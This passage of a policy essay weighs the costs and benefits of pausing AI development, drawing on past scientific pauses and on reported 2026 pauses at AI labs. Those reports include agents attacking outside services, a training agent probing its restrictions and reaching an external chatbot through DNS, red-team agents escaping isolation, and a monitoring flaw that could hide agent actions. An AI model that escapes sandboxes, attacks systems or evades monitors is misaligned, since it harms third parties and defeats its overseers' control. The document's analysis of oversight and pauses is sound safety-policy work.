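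The remaining disagreement is mostly about q, which depends on how much of the risk the planned work would remove if people did it, and how likely they are to do it before time runs out. Suppose better safety methods and rules would remove half the risk. If there is a 60% chance that companies and governments put them in place, q is 0.3 and waiting is worthwhile, but at a 20% chance q falls to 0.1 and it isn't. Two people who agree about the technology could still reach opposite conclusions because one has more faith in governments.

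The choice of L and c matters too. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would set L much higher relative to c, so even a small q would justify waiting. Carlsmith's range for the reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay, 0.1 to 1 percentage point, corresponds to a q of only 0.01 to 0.1 when p is 0.1. A delay could also make q negative if it let a more reckless developer take the lead.

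Policymakers need to repeat the calculation as the delay continues, because the easiest safety work may come first. If the risk starts at 10%, and each year of waiting averts a tenth of the remaining risk but does as much harm as adding 0.5 percentage points of risk, then waiting is justified for seven years. An eighth year would do more harm than good, even though the risk would still be 4.8%.

### Pausing now or later

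The value of a one-year slowdown also depends on when it starts. Scher and colleagues propose halting AI development as soon as governments can agree to it, before anyone trains a dangerous model. If governments waited, more chips would also spread around the world, making them harder to track, and governments would have time to build secret AI facilities.

There are also good reasons to wait before slowing down. Bostrom argues that researchers could learn more from later models. Those models could also help with the research and with drafting the treaty, and clearer signs of danger might persuade politicians who now see no need to act.

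In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes for the research group Forethought, proposes that the United States promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once a threshold is crossed. The threshold would mark the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. A panel of leading experts would decide when the threshold had been crossed, using technical benchmarks and perhaps figures on investment and economic growth as guidelines.

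MacAskill wants the month-long pause to start before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and before one country becomes far more powerful than all others. But it should start late enough that politicians can see the intelligence explosion coming and use AI to help them think. During the pause, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal AI models. MacAskill expects the United States would still make the main decisions.

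A one-month pause is short enough for a leading country to accept. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, so the United States could stop for a month and keep most of its lead. But a pause that short would do little to help ordinary lawmaking catch up. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, pausing for one month reduces its growth over 24 months from 64-fold to about 54-fold.

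A convention also could not write treaties on all these subjects from scratch in a month. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years on a verification protocol and still failed. MacAskill answers that people would do most of the work beforehand, as they often do before a country adopts a new constitution, and that delegates could extend the pause if they needed longer. The proposal is therefore most useful as a deadline, because governments and think tanks that knew a convention was coming would have a reason to prepare drafts for it.

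The rule works only if progress is neither too fast nor too slow. If AI advanced from the threshold to superintelligence within weeks, delegates might meet too late, although governments could arrange for the pause to begin automatically. If the advance took decades, governments could use ordinary diplomacy. MacAskill thinks it will most likely take months or a few years. The panel could also declare an intelligence explosion too early, or keep waiting for benchmarks to move together when they never do. By September 2026, Amodei thought recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry, but no government had appointed a panel or promised to pause.

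The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a much longer schedule called Plan A. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it as an agreement between the United States and China in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, followed by a pause from 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, until 2040. Negotiators would have six years before the pause to develop verification, and researchers would then have five years with very capable systems. But both governments would have to recognise when AI had reached that level and stop there. Pausing so late could also allow the country that was behind to catch up when AI was already very powerful.

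The five kinds of work can start at different times. Governments could start negotiating and building verification equipment immediately, since neither depends on better AI. A slowdown now would give them longer to finish and would still let safety researchers study somewhat stronger models. If governments waited for clear evidence of danger before starting, they would have to build the tools for enforcing a pause after it had already begun.

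### Objections to a slowdown

Miotti argues that a slowdown leaves the threat of extinction in place, which in effect puts q close to zero. That would be right if nothing people did beforehand could change the danger at launch. An extra year of life for everyone would still be worth something, but it would not make humanity's survival more likely.

However, the ban that Miotti wants would take time to arrange. His plan begins with agreements between pairs of countries. He points out that British parliamentarians called for a ban within three days of a warning from Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic, but their government still refused. A slowdown that gave campaigners two more years before anyone could build superintelligence might raise the chance of a ban in time. It could also weaken support for a ban if voters and politicians concluded that the companies had dealt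 with the problem.

Scher and colleagues worry that even five years might not be enough. They think leaders would want years to deal with problems such as unemployment even if researchers solved alignment quickly. They also doubt that AI could shorten the work by doing alignment research. Early systems might be unable to solve the problem. More capable ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build, and people would need good reason to trust their results.

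This is a strong argument against fixing an end date in advance. It does not show that a shorter delay is worthless, and Scher and colleagues do not claim that it is. A government that could get two years but not twenty should still compare those two years with none. But everyone might treat the end of the period as permission to continue, even if nobody had solved the problem. Finke also warns that interest groups could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

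Sceptics doubt that governments would do anything useful with the time. Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore raises a version of this objection in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. He asks what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, how well people would need to understand AI systems, and who would check. Without answers, he argues, a pause is "merely a deferral". He also worries that regulators and analysts who increasingly rely on AI may be losing the judgement they need to govern it, and more time would not restore that.

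The political response to Amodei's essay gives the sceptics some support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Leaders who don't believe in the danger have little reason to use a delay to prepare for it. Some may also work more slowly under less time pressure, in which case q could stay near zero however long the delay lasted.

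Safety researchers could still use the time without waiting for politicians, and companies could agree on common tests. These uses would probably raise q less than binding rules, since a company could ignore the results whenever acting on them became expensive. Governments that wanted more from a slowdown could publish a list of tasks before it began, each with a deadline and someone responsible. For example, they might promise a working inspection of one large data centre within six months and a common test for dangerous cyber abilities within a year. If they missed the early deadlines, they would learn that the slowdown was achieving little and still have time to change the plan.

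## What past pauses produced

Scientists, governments and companies have stopped risky work several times while they looked for better rules or safeguards. The useful questions about each pause are what stopped and for how long, who complied, which rule or safeguard resulted, and whether people could have got the same result without stopping. Answering the last question always involves some guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

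The cases are few and probably not typical. People remember them partly because most led to a conference, a policy or a treaty, while a pause that achieved nothing is easy to forget. Most also involved either a small research community or a single company. Only the nuclear test moratorium restrained rival powers, which makes it the closest comparison to an agreement between the United States and China.

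| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | Main result, and when it was ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Until a conference had met | 7 months | US research guidelines, 16 months after the pause ended |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | 60 days | One year | US funding criteria, a month after it ended |
| US funding of gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Until the government adopted a new policy | 3 years 2 months | Review framework, on the day it ended |
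| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | One year | 2 years 10 months | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 23 months after it ended |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | None announced | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring, partly during the pause |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Until OpenAI had met two conditions | 11 days | Network repairs during the pause, a shutdown system in November |
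| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Still under way in early December | Not yet clear |

The H5N1 and nuclear pauses both lasted far longer than planned. In three of the four older cases, the main rule came after at least some of the work had resumed. A government planning a slowdown should therefore expect some results to come late, and decide beforehand which temporary rules would apply until then.

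### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Other recombinant DNA work could continue.

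The pause was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. Compliance was easier than it would be in AI because few laboratories had the technique, their scientists depended on the same journals and funding bodies, and they expected a decision within months.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the paused research on recombinant DNA, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. The precautions included sealed cabinets, filtered air and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, which probably made it easier to agree in four days.

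The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, though companies generally followed them too. Developing the weakened bacteria also took longer than the pause, and the NIH did not approve the first specially designed strain until 1976.

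The NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s the guidelines exempted most experiments or required only basic precautions. Some of the evidence for this came from NIH scientists who, working in a maximum-containment laboratory, put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The 1974 letter had asked scientists to postpone this kind of experiment, so they could justify relaxing the rules only by doing the suspect work under strict conditions.

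The revisions were quick because the NIH could make them itself, on the advice of a committee. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. If it had written the 1976 restrictions into a statute, each relaxation might have needed another vote.

The pause gave the scientists a strong reason to settle on common rules, although the NIH could have issued guidelines without it. The scientists wanted to get back to their experiments and had agreed not to until the conference met. The pause did much less to establish how dangerous the experiments were, and scientists learned that mainly after they had resumed.

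### Influenza research and gain-of-function funding

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. A US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that journals publish the work without the details.

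On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Work on vaccines and on tracking the natural virus continued. The halt ended up lasting a year, and researchers appear to have kept to it. The methods still became public during the halt, when the journals published revised versions of the two papers in the first half of 2012 after the advisory board changed its mind about them.

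In March 2012 the US government adopted a policy for reviewing federally funded research that could be misused. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, but only in countries that had decided on safety conditions. Laboratories with US funding had to wait until February, when the health department adopted criteria for funding such experiments.

Officials could probably have produced the policy and the criteria without the halt. They could have reviewed grants while the research went on, and they were responding to a dispute over the two papers that had begun before the halt. The halt did prevent laboratories from creating more transmissible viruses in the meantime, which would have had some value even if no rule had followed.

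The US government imposed the next pause. In 2014 staff at its laboratories mishandled live anthrax, sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities) on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered experiments likely to make these viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals.

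The NIH told 21 existing projects to stop and later let 10 of them continue. The government also asked researchers with other funding to stop, but it could not make them, and the pause did not bind foreign laboratories without US funding.

Officials spent more than three years on the new policy. They commissioned a study of risks and benefits that ran to over 1,000 pages, held public meetings and received the advisory board's recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted a framework on 19 December, the day the NIH lifted the pause. From then on, a department panel had to review experiments expected to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus before the department would fund them.

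Withholding the money until a policy existed made it hard for the government to give up on writing one, but did not make the government work fast. Stopping the experiments also left the main gaps in the evidence unfilled. For example, the risk study found little reliable data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, and a government can collect that data only from operating laboratories.

The framework that the first pause produced reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, and critics said its scope was too narrow. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. The day before that date, more than a decade after the first pause, President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

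### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 180 monitoring posts could police a ban. The United States and Britain offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were due to open. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and then none of the three tested until September 1961.

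When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing in 1958, they signed no agreement and had no inspectors. France, which had made no promise, carried out its first test in February 1960. American scientists also secretly conducted dozens of experiments that released a tiny amount of nuclear energy, which President Eisenhower did not count as tests. Companies in an AI pause would have similar trouble deciding what it covered, such as whether a small training run to prepare for a large one would break their promise.

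Research during these years at first made a treaty harder to reach. Data from the last American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had believed. In 1959 American scientists also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The US government therefore wanted more inspections, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. But the US government also started a large research programme on detecting explosions, which greatly improved monitoring in later years.

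Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume nuclear tests but would give notice first. The Soviet Union announced only two days ahead that it would resume testing, began on 1 September 1961, and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The United States followed within two weeks, and the two countries' tests made 1962 the busiest year of nuclear testing ever.

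The Partial Test Ban Treaty came after the moratorium had collapsed. Negotiators completed it in Moscow in July 1963, in less than two weeks, by leaving out underground tests, which avoided the argument over inspections. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public fear of radioactive fallout had made both governments more willing to agree, and they had drafts from years of earlier talks. The moratorium had helped start those talks and kept them going for a while, but the treaty did not depend on the moratorium lasting.

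In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the political scientist Muhammad Amir argues that an AI pause among rivals fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, because each gives up an advantage trusting the other to do the same. He prefers rules that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force.

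The moratorium only partly supports his argument. Three hostile governments kept to it for almost three years without inspections, longer than his argument would imply. But one of them prepared a huge series of tests while the others held back. Large nuclear explosions were also much easier to detect than AI training is. Amir thinks AI has too few visible facilities for nuclear-style enforcement, although the large data centres that train frontier models are a partial exception.

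### The 2023 letter that no laboratory followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

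No laboratory paused, and no government required one to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Governments and AI companies still introduced new safety measures that year. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July, President Biden signed an executive order in October, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. The letter may have helped by drawing attention to the danger, though ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have attracted politicians' interest without it.

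This is the closest the record comes to a case without a pause, and it suggests that first versions of such rules did not require a six-month halt in training. But those rules were easy to undo. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause a year later.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development of Astra, a model it was preparing for release, until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI had found that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. The company voluntarily told the US administration on 7 August 2026, when it had already halted some training for another reason.

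### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI paused AI training partly because its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July and also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company stopped different parts of its research for different lengths of time.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers restored a limited, safer way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. During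 this training, agents can use tools and look for shortcuts.

The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but held back some smaller experiments. OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them.

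OpenAI put stronger barriers around any program that runs code written by a model, and redesigned its networks so that breaking into one part would not alone give access to the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Software now checks a model's internal activity as the model produces each fragment of text, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

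OpenAI had a better reason to stop than the scientists at Asilomar did. Its engineers were rebuilding the models' training environments, and continuing to train in them would have left other companies exposed to the same kind of attack. OpenAI could have written the monitoring software while training continued, but it probably could not have made the changes to live networks.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had separately deactivated and encrypted an already trained model, an internal research prototype involved in the attack.

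Astra's test results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the pause. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Its older model GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Some of the difference may come from changes to Astra's training that OpenAI would have made even without the pause.

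Other companies did not have to stop. In mid-August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, however, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

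### The September pause and its restart

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another agent escaped its restrictions while training on a search task without internet access. When its searches failed, it probed the restrictions and reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task.

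Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor flagged the contact after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The August procedure allowed 30 minutes for the most serious alerts, so either the monitor had given this one too low a priority or staff had missed the deadline. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services the same way, and its monitor had rated the seriousness of some of them too low.

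OpenAI first stopped only the affected run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes two conditions for restarting: OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). These conditions were clearer than the summer's but did not specify how much red-teaming would be enough. The company also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

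OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts from the incident on 20 September. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reports that OpenAI decided on the wider pause on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for only about six days.

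During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much web software, so the exercise made other organisations safer too. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's claim that it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

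OpenAI could have run these tests without pausing, and in August it said it was investing in automated ones. But it restarted its largest run that month with these weaknesses still undiscovered. The most useful thing the September pause achieved was probably to make OpenAI run the tests before it could resume training.

No outside body appears to have published a check of the September safeguards. From 21 July to 11 August, a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they assessed the version in place on or before 21 July, which OpenAI was already expanding. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it uses in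 practice, but the two groups had not verified this.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. OpenAI also did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That delay may be tolerable for a company's internal safety measure, but under a treaty, a rival government would want to know before training resumed.

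Another safeguard followed in November. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Before a model can produce output, its software must get permission from Control Room, and if Control Room fails, all requests are blocked until it works again. In September, though, most of the delay came after a person had started looking at the alert, and probably before anyone decided to act, so a faster switch would not have helped much. The monitor can now trigger a stop itself, which might shorten that delay.

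OpenAI built Control Room after training had resumed, so building it did not require a pause. The company has said it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Anthropic pointed out that people could already reproduce in rival systems the weakness that worried the department. An order to one company could not remove that danger. The order also halted the use of finished models rather than the training of new ones.

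Anthropic's later delay was voluntary. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

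Smaller research projects continued during Anthropic's pause. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also began to require tightly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

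Anthropic could have fixed those vulnerabilities during the training run, but it would have been harder to reassign so many people from the teams that normally do the training. Better protection for the weights is also more useful if it is ready before there is a new model to steal.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it may use the model for safety and security work but not for research to make future models more capable. This gives human researchers time to study the model before using it to build its successor. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend.

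*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before its stock market listing, and false statements in such a disclosure carry legal risk. But the company's products kept coming out on schedule, and Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research and what counts as research that makes models more capable, though the same work can easily be both.

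Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published a standard for how much progress is enough. Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have started work at the company, and they could confirm both the dates and the repairs. If they published their findings before training began, this would be the first 2026 pause in which someone other than the developer had checked the results before the restart.

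## What happens when a slowdown ends

A limit on training does not by itself stop companies from buying chips or researchers from finding better methods. Once the limit ended, developers could use everything that had accumulated. This stock of unused chips and methods is called an overhang, and concern about it is one of the main technical objections to slowing AI down. If a country slows down alone, its rivals will also have moved closer by the time it resumes, which limits how long it can wait.

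### How large the jump could be

Suppose governments cap training runs for two years at the size of the largest run so far. During that time, available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and better methods triple what each operation achieves every year. After two years, developers have 2.5² = 6.25 times as much computing power, and each operation achieves 3² = 9 times as much. When the cap lifts, the largest possible run can achieve 6.25 × 9, or about 56, times as much as the largest run before the cap.

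| During the two years | Growth from chips | Growth from methods | Largest run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research both continue | 6.25 | 9 | 56 times |
| Research slows to 1.5-fold a year | 6.25 | 2.25 | 14 times |
| Chip growth stops | 1 | 9 | 9 times |
| Research stops | 6.25 | 1 | 6.25 times |
| Both stop | 1 | 1 | No change |

The rate for methods comes from Ho's 2024 study, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. The rate for chips is a fairly low assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and using that rate instead would raise the total from 56 to 182. But companies were buying chips partly to train ever larger models, a reason they would lose under a cap. They would still need chips to serve customers.

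Multiplying the two gains overstates the jump if the cap stays at the same number of operations. Developers would keep training models up to the limit with the latest methods, so they would already have most of the ninefold gain before the cap ended. Lifting it would add only the 6.25-fold growth in chips. The full 56-fold jump applies to a complete pause, or to a cap that officials keep lowering to offset better methods.

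Capability tends to rise by similar amounts each time computation multiplies by ten, so a training run with 56 times as much effective computation, which counts better methods as extra computation, doesn't produce a model 56 times as capable. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, training computation grew about 10,000-fold and better methods added a factor of about 80. On a logarithmic scale, a 56-fold increase covers about three tenths of the distance between those two models. It equals about a year and a half of progress at the past rates, with computation growing 4.5-fold and methods improving 3-fold each year.

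Researchers need chips for their experiments, so stopping chip growth would probably also slow progress on methods. The figure in the third row of the table is therefore likely to be too high.

Developers might also be unable to use the whole overhang at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether a developer that resumes would catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or only grow at its old rate from where it stopped, and expects something in between. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and a paused developer also misses the revenue and research tools that intermediate models would have brought.

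There is little historical evidence of overhangs. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for them in other technologies and found none. A commenter on the article checked naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011 and thought the US navy, and perhaps the Italian one, showed a catch-up connected with the limits between the world wars. The other great powers' navies did not. The American case is weak evidence, because the approach of war would have led to rapid shipbuilding anyway.

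*Against argument from overhang risk* treats a recent hardware shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sharp jump. A commenter replies that chips would keep improving, and that after three years the same money might buy 64 times as much computation. That seems far too high. The earlier estimate of the cost of cheating used growth of 1.3-fold a year in computation per dollar, which would give a factor of about 2.2 over three years. But the commenter is right that a shortage at the start of a pause could be over by the end.

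### Whether a jump is worse than steady progress

Progress spread over two years may be safer than the same progress arriving in a few weeks. Safety researchers would have time to study each model before the next one arrived, and governments could deal with the problems of weaker systems first. Like Bostrom, AI Impacts thinks time is more valuable late in development. A pause that ended in a jump in progress would use up time early and leave less for that later stage.

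*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests part of this argument with a mathematical model. The model covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements. In the model, each month an AI system is in use adds risk, and so does each step to a stronger system. Safety research reduces both risks, while computing power quadruples every year.

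In this model, an early pause can reduce the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. After a 12-month pause at the start, developers have more chips and pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster, so the risk falls by almost five percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because people spend the year living with an AI system that is already dangerous.

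The result assumes that moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous however fast developers do it. Critics who worry about overhang reject this assumption. Gan acknowledges that catching up after a slowdown could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed.

Developers could also leave the overhang unused. A company that restarts a year late has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for safety research or customers. Gan calculates that if the company spends the pause on safety research and then keeps to the old pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. If a similar pause starts six weeks later and developers then catch up at full effort, the chance is 20%. In this model, the safety research therefore reduces risk much more than catching up adds to it. But that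 conclusion depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan presents the figures as a scenario.

### How long the leader can wait alone

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, though the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the current gap between the two countries may be closer to four months than seven.

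One of them is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot published those results itself and may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model. Stanford University's AI Index puts the performance gap between US and Chinese models at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This is consistent with a gap of several months, since a small difference in scores can take months to close.

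Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They do not know how long either country would then need to reach superintelligence. Six months is roughly how far behind that company is now, so they seem to assume that Chinese developers would keep advancing at their usual speed.

If the leading AI developer slows down, its followers might slow down too, because they learn from the leader through distillation, published ideas and experienced recruits. Chinese developers have particular reason to learn this way, since some spend far less on computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

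Gan's second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes this effect. A follower's speed is a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is its distance from the leader, and δ is the share of that distance it closes each month by learning from the leader. As G shrinks, there is less left to copy. If the leader halts, a follower with constant a catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The table applies this to a follower that starts six months behind.

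| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 58% | 9 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 94% | 18 months |

The 12-month figure in Gan's main scenario is weak evidence for a year, because the paper takes it from the AI Futures Project and uses it to calculate how much of the progress copying would have to explain. A reasonable range for a unilateral American pause is six months to a year, or less if the real gap is now four months.

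In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls using a lead over a rival to pause "burning a lead". The United States would be unwise to burn its whole lead, because it would restart level with its rival and could not pause again without falling behind if the next model turned out to be dangerous.

Better security could lengthen the lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds about three months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds about one and a half. The model does not account for how hard either would be. Chip restrictions can slow a rival's research, but they can also lead it to develop its own chips. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei's phones.

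A country that slows down alone can increase the danger to the world. Gan considers a rule that makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly risk gets too high. The rule cuts the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the combined risk from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing. The leader slows down most at the end, when models are most dangerous, so two countries end up with such models instead of one.

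### What changes if China joins

Most people who want a pause want other countries to take part. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that even Pause AI, which it describes as the most extreme group, mainly asks for an international treaty that China would have to sign.

If China joined an American pause, the time gained would depend on how soon the next-closest developer caught up. Scher and colleagues think this would probably take a couple of years unless the United States and China enforced the restrictions worldwide. That is about four times as long as they expect the United States to gain by pausing alone.

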